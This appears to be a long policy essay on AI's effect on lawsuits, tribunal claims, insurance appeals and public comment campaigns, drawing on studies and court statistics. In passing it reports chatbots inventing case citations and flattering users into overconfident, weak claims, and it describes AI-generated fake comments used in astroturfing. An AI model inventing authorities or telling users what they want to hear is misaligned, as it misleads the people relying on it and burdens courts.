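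They also checked the complaints themselves for AI writing, running a random sample of 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could easily be anywhere from 13% to 24%. The sample also mixes complaints by lawyers with complaints by people representing themselves, and comes from a public archive that contains too few of the latter. It therefore shows that AI writing has reached the courts, but not how many people representing themselves use it.

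Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, took a different approach to a similar set of about 2.8 million filings. Before ChatGPT, the share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Afterwards it grew by about 3 points a year and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025. Growth sped up gradually, with no clear jump when ChatGPT appeared, as one would expect if people learned about the tool from one another.

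To find AI-written text, Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 pro se complaints in civil rights cases and a mixed group of cases under other federal statutes. The test combined three ways that chatbot text differs from human writing: its sentences are more even in length, it overuses certain words, and its vocabulary varies more within a passage. Cohen-Sasson ranked every complaint on each measure and flagged those with an average rank above the 75th percentile. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also passed that threshold, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the earlier rate from the later one. The difference was 13.9% of complaints in free prose and 4.3% of those on standard court forms, which have less room for pasted chatbot text.

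Unlike Pangram's method, this one is open to inspection, but it is cruder. It can flag a careful writer who never used a chatbot and miss someone who rewrote a chatbot's draft. Flagging rates closely followed ChatGPT's number of users, but this is weak evidence of chatbot use because almost any two things that rose steadily from 2023 to 2025 would show the same pattern. All three habits now also appear together in the same complaint much more often than chance would predict, which is stronger evidence.

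Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy overlooked hardship and politics. Filings without lawyers began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt climbed towards $18.8 trillion, and people who can't pay a credit card bill can't afford a lawyer. In 2025, the federal government stopped bringing many of the cases it used to bring on behalf of ordinary people. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which protects borrowers, had dropped or cut back 42 enforcement actions by October. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new lawsuits and lost 70% of its lawyers.

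Debt doesn't explain the pattern well. People who fall behind on their debts mostly come to court as defendants, yet the number of self-represented defendants fell. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of pro se plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts give to people who can't afford the filing fee, dropped from 42.3% to 35.9%. Reduced federal enforcement is a better explanation, since it would produce more plaintiffs with the kinds of claim that grew. But it can account for only part of the jump in 2025. The pro se share had already reached 14.5% in fiscal year 2024, which ended before the government changed.

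Estimates of how much pro se filings rose around the last big recession differ. A Georgetown Law piece puts the rise at 42% between 2008 and 2012. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* puts it at nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, based on data from the federal courts' administrative office. Filings in 2025 were 79% above their earlier average, a larger rise than hard times alone have produced before.

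The response also objects that nobody had tested Pangram on legal writing and that similar programs wrongly flag people whose first language isn't English. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which is a good answer to the first objection but a weaker answer to the second, because the archive contains relatively few complaints by people without lawyers. The count of filings doesn't depend on Pangram.

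AI is probably the main cause of the surge, but nobody has measured its contribution. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that the important question is whether AI leads people to file cases they otherwise wouldn't have.

### Better-looking complaints, more dismissals

Galanter's account suggests that easier drafting should bring in new litigants without making them much more likely to win. Cohen-Sasson's results fit this account fairly well. Among recent complaints in free prose, 79.4% of those flagged as AI-written came from people new to the sample, compared with 70.2% of the rest. This is evidence against the idea that a few habitual litigants are responsible. The flagged complaints also looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the rest.

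Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. Of the flagged cases, 47.8% ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0% of the others. When a court clearly ruled for one side, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases (about 3 of 47) and 8.4% of the others (about 28 of 333). These are too few wins for the difference to mean much.

Cohen-Sasson offers three possible reasons for the extra dismissals. Chatbots are good at legal-sounding prose, but judges look for specific facts. Easier drafting may bring in weaker cases that people would once have given up on. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so a person with a poor claim may come away more confident, when a lawyer would often have warned them not to sue. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer interviewed by Law360 Pulse, described a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently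 with AI. The court dismissed her case, although Tyminski thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

Part of the gap may arise because Cohen-Sasson compared only finished cases. AI-flagged complaints became more common over time, so they are newer on average, and the new cases that have already finished are the ones that ended quickly. Dismissals tend to come early. Shah and Levy avoided this problem by following every case for the same length of time, 180 days. Among pro se cases that ended within that time, dismissals rose only from about 60% to 63%, settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. Wins stayed below 1%. However, these figures cover all pro se cases, so a bad effect on the minority written with AI would be hard to see.

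Even if the dismissal gap is real, more people can get a hearing while the success rate falls. Suppose courts once received 1,000 complaints from self-represented plaintiffs and dismissed 53.6% of them, leaving 464. Cohen-Sasson found that average filings by these plaintiffs rose by 54.7%, which would add 547 complaints. If courts dismissed 61.1% of the additional complaints, about 213 more would go forward.

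| | Filed | Dismissed | Not dismissed | Share not dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filings | 1,000 | 536 | 464 | 46.4% |
| Extra filings | 547 | 334 | 213 | 38.9% |
| Total | 1,547 | 870 | 677 | 43.8% |

The share of cases that survive dismissal falls by almost three percentage points, but the number rises by 46%. The 213 survivors include people who settled, withdrew or later lost, so not all of them won. The calculation assumes that every extra complaint is AI-written and that none of these people would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell by about 1,000 a quarter over the same period, while pro se filings rose by about 2,300. If that fall came entirely from people choosing to represent themselves, only about 300 of the 547 would be new to court, and just under 120 of them would survive dismissal. That assumption is pessimistic, because in one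 of the two groups of cases that Cohen-Sasson studied closely, the fall in represented filings began before ChatGPT, and in the other there was no fall.

The rise in settlements is probably the best sign that some people gained. Among pro se cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy counted about 390 settlements a quarter before AI and more than 900 by mid-2025. They don't report how much money or other relief the plaintiffs received, and many of the settlements may have been small.

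The falling share of fee waivers suggests that the people who gain from AI aren't necessarily the poorest. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and organizations about suing four universities that had rejected his son. When nobody would take the cases, he and his son drafted the complaints with AI. Zhong told Law360 Pulse that AI had also helped him answer threats that he would have to pay the other side's legal fees. In August 2026, he partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. Zhong is better off than most people who sue without a lawyer, but he was still an occasional litigant facing institutions with far greater legal resources.

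Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much a model helps people without lawyers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) points out that in the usual legal benchmarks, an expert has already picked out the relevant facts. A person without a lawyer may bury the crucial fact in a long story, leave it out, or start from a popular misconception about the law. If the model fills in a missing fact without saying so, it will confidently answer the wrong question. Lawyers know what to tell the model and can spot a bad answer, so better models could help them more than they help everyone else. The paper relies mostly on tests of models from 2025 and earlier, and the problem may be smaller now, though a model still can't know about a document its user never mentioned.

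### People who get sued

In most lawsuits between ordinary people and large organizations, the organization is the one suing. Galanter thought that the great bulk of litigation consisted of parties that often go to court suing parties that rarely do, such as lenders suing debtors and landlords suing tenants, and compared much of it to mass processing. In America these cases mostly go to state courts, which handle over 90% of civil litigation. If the defendant doesn't answer in time, the court can enter a default judgment, which means the plaintiff wins without a contest.

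A chatbot could help more in a case the defendant might lose by default than in a federal civil rights case. Filing even a mediocre answer to the complaint can prevent a default, which could greatly improve the defendant's chances. But the chatbot can only help a defendant who has opened the notice, understood the deadline and decided to fight the case.

Many people never get as far as filing. Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes research on evictions in Los Angeles County, where nearly 92% of landlords and about 14% of tenants had lawyers in 2023. More than half of the tenants never filed an answer, and about a third of cases ended in default judgment.

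Debt collection has the same weakness. Georgetown Law's author says that a handful of companies bring most of the predatory debt suits, that they aim to win by default, and that corporate filers in state courts already use AI. If a collector uses AI to file twice as many suits and the same proportion of debtors fail to answer, it wins twice as many uncontested judgments without improving its arguments. This is a simple example of the capture objection, since the stronger side gains from easier drafting while the weaker side never uses it.

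A randomized trial in Los Angeles may show what does help. Stanford researchers and the county's Superior Court are testing a new eviction notice that combines a clearer paper notice with text-message reminders and free remote access to court documents. The trial does not test AI. Bernal and Caspi (2026) registered what appears to be the same trial in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, and will measure the share of cases in which tenants file an answer and the share that end in default.

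The same team is also piloting AI tools. One asks people about their problem and directs them to suitable legal help. Another checks default judgments for legal errors before the court enters them, so it could protect tenants who never responded, which a chatbot on the tenant's phone cannot do. The trials have not yet produced results, so there is little evidence from Los Angeles on whether AI help changes outcomes.

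### How judges are responding

Federal courts have few ways to get through more work in a given time. Only Congress can add federal judgeships, and its last comprehensive expansion was in 1990. Shah and Levy report that the judiciary's interim guidance forbids judges from using AI to draft opinions. Cases filed without a lawyer also take more effort, because judges have to read the complaints generously and overlook technical mistakes.

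So far the courts have kept up, resolving about the same proportion of pro se cases within 180 days as before the pandemic. Total civil filings in 2025 were about 14% above the earlier average, a much smaller increase than in pro se filings. This is some evidence against the disorder objection, according to which waits would lengthen and there would be few extra successes. But Shah and Levy worry about an arms race in which both sides keep adding motions without settling more disputes. They also worry that federal agencies will be sued faster than they can respond, which would strengthen individuals against the government but could slow the agencies' other work.

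Chatbots sometimes cite cases that don't exist, which adds to the work of judges and opposing lawyers, who have to look each one up. The Law Reporters' *Justice by Chatbot* cites a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, that records nearly 1,000 reprimands by American judges for misusing AI in filings. That is a small number compared with more than 40,000 pro se cases a year, but it includes only the mistakes that judges noticed and chose to criticize. Lawyers are among the offenders, and Lou and Shin mention invented material in filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026.

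Some judges have tried to keep AI out altogether, including a federal judge in Ohio who forbids lawyers and pro se litigants to use it in preparing any filing. In *Lawyers’ Monopoly and the Promises of AI*, the federal appeals judge Stephanos Bibas (2025) doubts that special rules add much, because Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules already lets judges punish people who fail to check their facts and legal authorities. He would apply Rule 11 to pro se litigants too, but make allowance because they can't always tell when a chatbot has made up a case. His approach seems better for spreading power, because a large firm can obey a ban by giving the work to junior lawyers, while a person with no lawyer may have to give up.

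*When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026) describes other courts that advise self-represented people about AI without recommending particular products. Individual judges also object to the volume of material litigants file. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, dismissed one pro se suit, warning that a litigant "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court".

A larger change would be to simplify court procedures so that drafting matters less. Bibas reads the research as showing that lawyers make a difference in formal, adversarial courts, but that their value is much less clear in informal ones, where the judge can ask what happened. He points to a small-claims system in one California county that handled around 5,000 cases a year in a single courtroom, with cases reaching trial in an average of 57 days. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple federal cases to magistrate judges,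 who assist the main judges, or creating a new lower court that would sort the simplest ones mostly with AI. Simpler procedures would reduce the repeat player's advantage in expertise, even over people who never use a chatbot.

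## Complaints and appeals to tribunals, insurers and public agencies

Most disputes between a person and an institution never reach a federal court. A sacked worker goes to a tribunal, a patient appeals to the insurer that refused to pay, and a disabled person asks a benefits agency to reconsider its decision. Starting a complaint or appeal is usually cheap and doesn't require a lawyer, so the main obstacle is the effort of pursuing it.

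### Effort as a hidden form of rationing

Administrative burden is the time, knowledge and effort a person must spend to obtain something from an institution. The policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, in *Administrative Burden* (2018), divide it into three costs. Learning costs come from finding out that a right exists and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs come from forms, evidence and deadlines. Psychological costs are the stress, the stigma and the feeling of being at an official's mercy. Herd and Moynihan argue that politicians sometimes create these burdens on purpose, because a longer form can reduce spending without a vote to cut it.

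Some economists have defended burdensome procedures because they expect people who need something badly to make more effort to get it. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li tested this in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), using the closure of local Social Security offices in the United States. After a closure, applications for disability benefits in the surrounding area fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. The closures therefore kept out a larger share of people who qualified than of people who didn't, and some of the largest effects were on people with little education.

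A chatbot makes it easier to bring a claim. It can tell a dismissed worker which claims exist and fill in the form, and she can ask it basic questions without embarrassment. An institution that has relied on the effort of claiming to limit the number of claims then has to handle more of them or restrict them openly.

### British employment tribunals

Employment tribunals hear disputes between workers and employers in England, Wales and Scotland, and charge no fee. Press reports of their backlog vary widely because claims can be counted in several ways. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), 70,000 claims by individual workers were open at the end of June. Adding the lead case from each group claim brings the total to 77,600, and counting every worker in each group brings it to 537,000. Individual claims are the best guide to the effect of chatbots,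 because a single equal pay dispute can add thousands of claims to the group figures.

The tribunals received 14,000 individual claims between April and June 2026, 28% more than a year earlier. They closed 6,100, 6% fewer, and the backlog grew by 51% over the year. The ministry thinks it may still be counting about 3% too many open cases, which is too small an error to explain the growth.

AI can't be the whole explanation for the growing backlog, because the tribunals also finished fewer cases. Legal Futures' *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall* gives totals for the year to March 2026, counting individual claims and lead cases together. New cases rose by 36% to 52,840, while completed cases fell by almost 13% to 27,379, a gap of about 25,500. If new cases had stayed at the previous year's level, the gap would still have been about 11,500. Longer,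 AI-written claims may be part of the reason judges finish fewer cases, but EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that the judges themselves call the evidence for this anecdotal.

New employment law is the other common explanation, but the biggest change to dismissal claims in the Employment Rights Act 2025 can't explain a rise that was already under way in 2025, because it doesn't start until January 2027. The change lets workers bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim after six months in a job instead of two years. Harris, in *Employment Tribunal Backlog Continues to Grow*, says that lawyers widely expect the Act to bring a further surge. After January 2027, it will be much harder to tell the effect of the law from the effect of AI.

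Employers have mixed impressions of how much AI-written complaints contribute to workplace disputes. In a survey covered by Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom*, one in three of the British employers who had seen more disputes called such complaints a significant cause.

By April 2026 the average employment tribunal case took 59.6 weeks, nearly three months longer than a year earlier. Delay usually favours the employer, which keeps the disputed money in the meantime, while a worker who has lost her income may accept a poor settlement. In a few kinds of case, including whistleblowing, a judge can order interim relief, which continues a dismissed worker's pay until the full hearing. Requests for this relief need urgent hearings, which delay other cases. *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in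 claims* (Dino, 2026) describes new guidance that stresses how strong a case must be to get it. The guidance may shorten the queue, but it could also discourage some of the people a long wait hurts most from applying.

### Australia's Fair Work Commission

The Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, settles disputes about dismissals, sets minimum pay and approves collective agreements between employers and staff. It used to receive slightly more than 30,000 cases a year. The number rose to about 40,000 in the year to June 2024 and to 44,075 the year after. The Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports another 44,039 in ten months, a rate of almost 53,000 a year. The widely reported 70% increase over three years is based on that rate.

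In *President's statement*, the Commission's president, Hatcher (2026), infers that AI is the main cause. Dismissal claims used to rise and fall with the labour market, but this pattern ended at about the time chatbots became popular, and AI-generated language is now widespread in applications. According to Dynamic Business, Hatcher also gave ChatGPT a partly invented story about his own dismissal. In less than ten minutes, he had a claim ready to file and an estimate that he could expect between $15,000 and $40,000.

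The general manager's statement describes other sources of strain. More applicants now represent themselves, and the Commission has several large pay cases to decide. A court ruling also requires the Commission, before it tries to mediate certain claims, to settle any dispute about whether it can hear them. This led to about 1,400 extra decisions in two and a half years. The Commission also has to cut its budget by about 11%, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026).

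The Commission's service has become slower. In emails released by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the Commission says it processed 57% of new applications within three working days, against a target of 90%. The number of cases waiting for a decision from its members was 45% higher than a year before. It was also taking longer to approve collective agreements, so the surge in individual claims may be delaying pay deals that cover whole workplaces, including some workers who have never had a dispute.

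Employers bear costs too. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims with new Guidance* mentions one employer that saw a nearly tenfold rise in contested dismissals after early 2024, and companies that spent hundreds of thousands of dollars defending speculative claims. Hall & Wilcox is a law firm that advises employers, and these are probably extreme examples. But when a claim is free to write and expensive to answer, an employer has a reason to settle even a weak one. This gives workers more bargaining power without making the results fairer, and it is hardest on small businesses, which may have no more legal expertise than their staff.

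There is little evidence on whether applicants who use AI do better. In *Landmark AI victory in Fair Work Commission*, McNamara (2026) reports that AI helped a worker win a dispute over casual employment. Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* adds that AI cost another worker $1,230. Two cases are too few to answer the question, and the Fair Work Commission's statements of March and May don't include success rates.

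### Is AI really the cause?

*Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, by the legal scholars Tomlinson and Meers, replies to Hatcher and to Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, who expects AI to produce many more claims. Tomlinson and Meers accept that this could happen, but argue that nobody has yet established whether, where or how far it has, and that demand for tribunals often changes for local reasons, such as a new law. They also ask how AI would increase claims. It might tell people that a tribunal exists, help them recognize that their problem is a legal one, or make the paperwork easier. The right response depends on which of these is happening. For example, if people are learning about rights they always had, a tribunal that made its forms harder would shut out the people it exists to serve.

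The Commission has since published research that allows a rough test of AI's role in the increase. Consultants surveyed 408 applicants, and HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* reports that roughly 40% had used AI to prepare or manage their case. If the caseload has grown by 70%, about 41% of today's cases are additional (0.7 ÷ 1.7). AI could therefore account for the whole increase only if almost none of its users would have applied without it, which is hard to believe. It could account for more than half if slightly more than half of its users would not have applied without it, which is quite possible.

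This calculation is crude because the 70% covers all of the Commission's work, not just individual disputes, and some applicants may not have admitted using AI. Commission members noticed signs of AI in 50–75% of their cases, although that includes documents written by employers. Hatcher's claim that AI is the principal cause still looks plausible, but AI seems unlikely to be the only cause.

Between July and September 2025, unfair dismissal claims were 43% above their three-year average. General protections claims, which allege that an employer punished someone for a reason the law forbids, such as making a complaint, rose more. Those involving a dismissal were up by 57%, and those without one by 135%. The number of claims without a dismissal is erratic, and fell from 694 to 559 in the following quarter, but it remained well above the earlier average. The consultants found that chatbots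 direct people who haven't worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal towards general protections, which has no minimum period of service. Chatbots therefore seem to have helped people learn which claims they could bring, as well as complete the paperwork.

According to Wolters Kluwer's summary, *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026), the same research found that AI lowers the "administrative, cognitive and emotional barriers" that used to make some people give up. These barriers are close to Herd and Moynihan's three costs. But the research also found that AI gives some applicants false confidence by agreeing with them or inventing legal support. Applicants who accepted a chatbot's answers at face value were more likely to bring weak claims and expect too much money, while more careful users asked it to argue against them.

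British figures support Tomlinson and Meers's caution. Everyone in Britain could use the same chatbots, yet in April to June 2026 appeals about social security benefits rose by 55% and immigration appeals fell by 21%. Immigration appeals had grown earlier because the government was working through old asylum claims, so more people had refusals they could appeal. Within social security, appeals about a disability benefit paid mainly for children rose by 187%, compared with 52% for the main disability benefit for adults. A difference that large suggests a cause specific to the benefit. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to know the share of refused people who appeal, which total caseloads don't show.

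The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* reports similar patterns at New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority. Changes in employment law can't explain these patterns, because they don't affect tenants' or bank customers' complaints. The case that AI is a major cause is therefore fairly strong in Australia but still unproven in Britain.

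### Appeals against American health insurers

American health insurance shows how much the effort of filing an appeal can deter people, even when filing is free. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025), by the health policy research organization KFF, reports that insurers selling plans through the federal marketplace denied about one claim in five. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of the denials, and the insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals. Many denials involve duplicate bills or missing paperwork, so not every unappealed denial means that a patient gave up on care they were owed.

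KFF's figures for Medicare Advantage, the government-funded private plans for older and disabled Americans, are more informative because they concern requests to approve treatment in advance. Insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals, about 306,000, succeeded at least in part. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But even if appeals of the other 2.8 million refusals had succeeded only half as often, they would have overturned more than a million refusals at least in part.

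Several AI tools now draft appeals against health insurance denials. Fight Health Insurance, which the software engineer Holden Karau created, and Counterforce Health both turn a denial letter and some medical details into an appeal that cites the policy and relevant research. Claimable, which charges for its appeals, has reported that more than 80% of them succeed, but Medicare Advantage patients who appealed in 2023 did about as well, and few of them could have used such a tool. The greatest benefit probably comes from getting more people to appeal at all, which a success rate doesn't measure.

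Insurers adopted automation before patients did. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with a system that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. Cigna disputed the account and said that the system sped up payment for routine tests. Patients have sued UnitedHealth over a program that predicts how long someone will need care after leaving hospital, alleging that it had a 90% error rate. They based that figure on how often appeals succeeded, which tends to exaggerate the error rate because few people appeal. UnitedHealth says that the program doesn't make coverage decisions. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make any decision that care is medically unnecessary.

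A patient whose claim is denied appeals first to the insurer and, if that fails, can usually request an outside review, which the insurer generally pays for. A surge of appeals therefore burdens mainly the company that issued the denials, whereas a surge of tribunal claims burdens a public body and delays everyone else in the queue. In principle, this gives insurers a reason to make better initial decisions.

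An example with invented numbers suggests that more appeals may not give insurers enough incentive to stop wrongly denying claims. An insurer wrongly denies 1,000 claims worth $500 each. If 1% of the patients appeal and win, it keeps $495,000. If AI raises the share who appeal to 30% and they all win, it keeps $350,000, minus the cost of 300 reviews. Wrong denials would remain profitable unless each review cost more than about $1,170, and AI could also make reviews cheaper. The extra appeals would help 290 patients, but regulators would probably have to add penalties to make wrong denials unprofitable.

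### Who bears the burden of each response

Institutions can respond to high volumes in several ways, and most of these put some of the burden back on people.

| Response | Who bears most of the burden | Effect on the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | People with little money | Faces fewer claims, good and bad |
| Length limits | People who can't tell which facts matter | Small, since lawyers are used to limits |
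| Disclosure of AI use | Everyone who fills in the form | Small, but professionals may have extra duties |
| Automated triage | People with unusual cases, or without internet access | Spends less on answering weak claims |
| Better first decisions | The institution that makes the decisions | Loses what it saved through mistakes |

From 2013, a worker in Britain who claimed unfair dismissal had to pay £1,200 to take the case to a hearing, and the number of claims fell by about two thirds. The government hoped to deter weak claims, but the proportion of successful claims went down, as the Supreme Court noted when it struck the fees down in 2017 in a case brought by the trade union Unison. Immigration appeals still carry a fee. Non-payment ended 17% of the appeals that the immigration tribunal closed between April and June 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Judges allowed 38% of the appeals they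 decided, so some of the people who didn't pay probably had good cases. Schneier and Sanders's idea of a fee that rises with each filing would be fairer, but it would do little about a surge of people who each file once.

Length limits look more promising now than they did before AI. CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* describes schools and public bodies that receive long complaints full of confident legal mistakes. CMS, a law firm, calls this an uneven playing field that favours the complainant, who can keep sending text while the institution must still investigate fairly and give reasons. The institution has more work but still decides the complaint, so the complainant has gained less power than the phrase implies. CMS also points out that organizations often don't have to answer every point. A chatbot that can write ten pages can cut them to one, so a limit adds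 little work for its user. It would be harder on people without AI, unless the form also asked simple questions. The Employment Lawyers Association has proposed combining focused questions with word limits for British tribunals, according to Gowling WLG, another law firm.

Since 20 October 2026, the Fair Work Commission has required anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for a case, beyond checking spelling, grammar or format, to say so and explain how they used it. They must also check, without using another AI tool, that the facts, quotations and legal cases are real. Witnesses must confirm that a statement reflects their own knowledge and words. The Commission may give less weight to a document that breaks these rules, order its author to pay the other side's costs or dismiss the case.

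The rules apply to employers too. Lawyers and other professional representatives must also link to every case they cite. The Commission didn't require this of people who represent themselves, because some might find adding links difficult. Asking more of the side with more help is a sensible way to discourage invented case law without widening the gap between the parties. But disclosure probably won't reduce the number of claims much, because, as Hall & Wilcox notes, AI has its greatest influence earlier, when people are deciding whether to claim.

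In one triage pilot, the Commission's staff aim to contact both sides within 14 days, often before the employer has written a response, and try to settle the dispute informally. Early results suggest that this can end many cases quickly. The Commission is also moving dismissal claims online and withdrawing the paper forms, except for people who need them. A bill introduced in June would give it more power over frivolous claims.

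The Employment Lawyers Association's more ambitious proposals would have AI give an early assessment of a claim's merits, which could correct the false confidence some people get from their own chatbots. The consultants in Australia suggested that the Commission consider providing its own chatbot. That would reduce applicants' reliance on ChatGPT, which about 77% of the AI users in the survey had used. But an overloaded tribunal has an interest in receiving fewer claims, so if its chatbot advised people against bringing them, someone independent would need to check how often that advice was wrong.

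Improving first decisions is the only one of these responses that saves work for both the claimant and the tribunal. It is most practical where one agency makes all the decisions. Between April and June 2026, British judges sided with the claimant in 60% of the social security appeals they heard, and in 67% of those about the main disability benefit. An agency with that record could prevent many appeals by collecting better evidence at the start. An employment tribunal can't do the same, because thousands of separate employers make the original decisions.

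### Overload and unmet need

A surge in claims reflects unmet need if the additional claimants win about as often as earlier ones did. It is closer to overload if most of them lose and everyone waits longer. Both can happen at once, because a tribunal may receive many good claims and lack the staff to hear them.

Britain's social security appeals may soon provide a useful test of whether a surge in appeals brings weaker cases. New appeals rose from 30,000 to 46,000 a quarter, while the tribunal closed 31,000. It has 129,000 cases open, or perhaps 5,000 fewer because of a counting problem, which is about a year's work. The success rate at hearings was 60%, the same as a year earlier, but it mostly reflects appeals filed before the surge began in late 2025, because cases closed in that quarter were on average 37 weeks old.

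Decisions on the extra appeals should start to dominate the figures in 2027. If all of the additional 16,000 appeals a quarter had no chance of succeeding, and judges heard them as often as the others, the success rate would drop from 60% to about 39%. If the rate stays near 60%, most of the extra appeals will have come from people the agency had wrongly refused, whether a chatbot prompted them to appeal or the agency had started refusing more claims.

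## AI-written comments to regulators and planning authorities

Public comments and planning objections concern decisions that affect a whole area, such as whether to discourage gas heaters or allow a block of flats, whereas an insurance appeal concerns one patient's case. Anyone may write in, and officials have to consider the letters but don't have to do what most of the writers want. So a letter influences the decision only if it tells officials something they didn't know or adds to the evidence that many people care.

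### Why officials count letters

Comments to regulators and planning authorities are legally a source of evidence and arguments, not votes. An American federal agency that proposes a rule must respond to the significant points in the comments it receives, and a court can overturn the rule if the agency ignores one. A British council must decide a planning application on the basis of its local plan and other planning considerations, such as traffic and flood risk, so one letter from a resident who knows the lane floods every winter should count for more than a hundred from people worried about the value of their houses.

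The number of objections matters in practice, though. Many British councils let staff decide routine applications but send one to a committee of elected councillors once enough people object. Elected officials also want to know how many voters a decision will anger. Campaigners have learned to supply many objections with varied wording. *Write an objection*, a guide for supporters from the British conservation charity Woodland Trust, advises against handing out a sample letter because officials value unique letters more. It recommends getting many people to object in their own words, however briefly.

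This advice makes sense as long as writing takes effort. An authority that receives a thousand different letters, instead of a thousand identical ones from an organization's long mailing list, has reason to think that a thousand people each spent time writing. A language model can now produce a thousand different letters in minutes.

### Fake comments before chatbots

Astroturfing, which means making an interested organization's campaign look like spontaneous support from many citizens, didn't need AI. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadband, received more than 22 million comments on its 2017 repeal of the net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York State investigators found that nearly 18 million of those comments were fake, according to the Associated Press (Arbel, 2021).

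Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments against net neutrality, at about 49 cents each. Its contractors copied names and addresses they already held and claimed the people had agreed to take part. One contractor used details stolen in a data breach. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, and investigators couldn't trace the source of another 1.6 million on that side.

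Forgery made the two sides more equal in a narrow sense, since one teenager submitted nearly as many fake comments as an entire industry. But the fakes on the two sides roughly cancelled out, and together they outnumbered the genuine comments by about four to one, so sincere commenters on both sides lost influence. The industry's internal documents described the aim as giving the Commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, so its comments were meant to justify a decision at least as much as to inform it.

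The penalties fell on the contractors, three of which agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. An organization that works through contractors can apparently benefit from forged support at little legal risk.

Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had caught this scheme because it was relatively crude, and that AI would make convincing fakes possible at the same scale. Max Weiss, a Harvard student, had already tested the idea in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019). He used a model far weaker than any current chatbot to write 1,001 comments, which he sent to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments received, and people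 he surveyed did no better than chance at telling them from human ones.

### The South Coast air district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules meant to move households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. People could still have bought gas appliances, but manufacturers would have paid a fee on each one and faced sales targets for electric models, rising to 90% by 2036. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

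More than 20,000 emails opposing the rules arrived before the vote. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished as GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced them to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, didn't answer questions about who paid for the campaign or what it cost. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent of Southern California Gas. The gas company publicly opposed the rules, but its connection to Klink doesn't prove that it paid for the campaign.

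Nobody knows how many of the emails were genuine. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that district staff contacted 172 of the named senders and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample of the senders, the share who knew nothing could be from about 15% to 95%. If all 172 had answered, the margin of error would have been less than eight percentage points.

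There were other warning signs. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and one thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. But CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the company contacted more than half a million people. If so, about 4% sent a message, which seems possible when sending takes only a click or two. The batch may well have included both messages from willing senders and messages sent in the names of people who never agreed to them.

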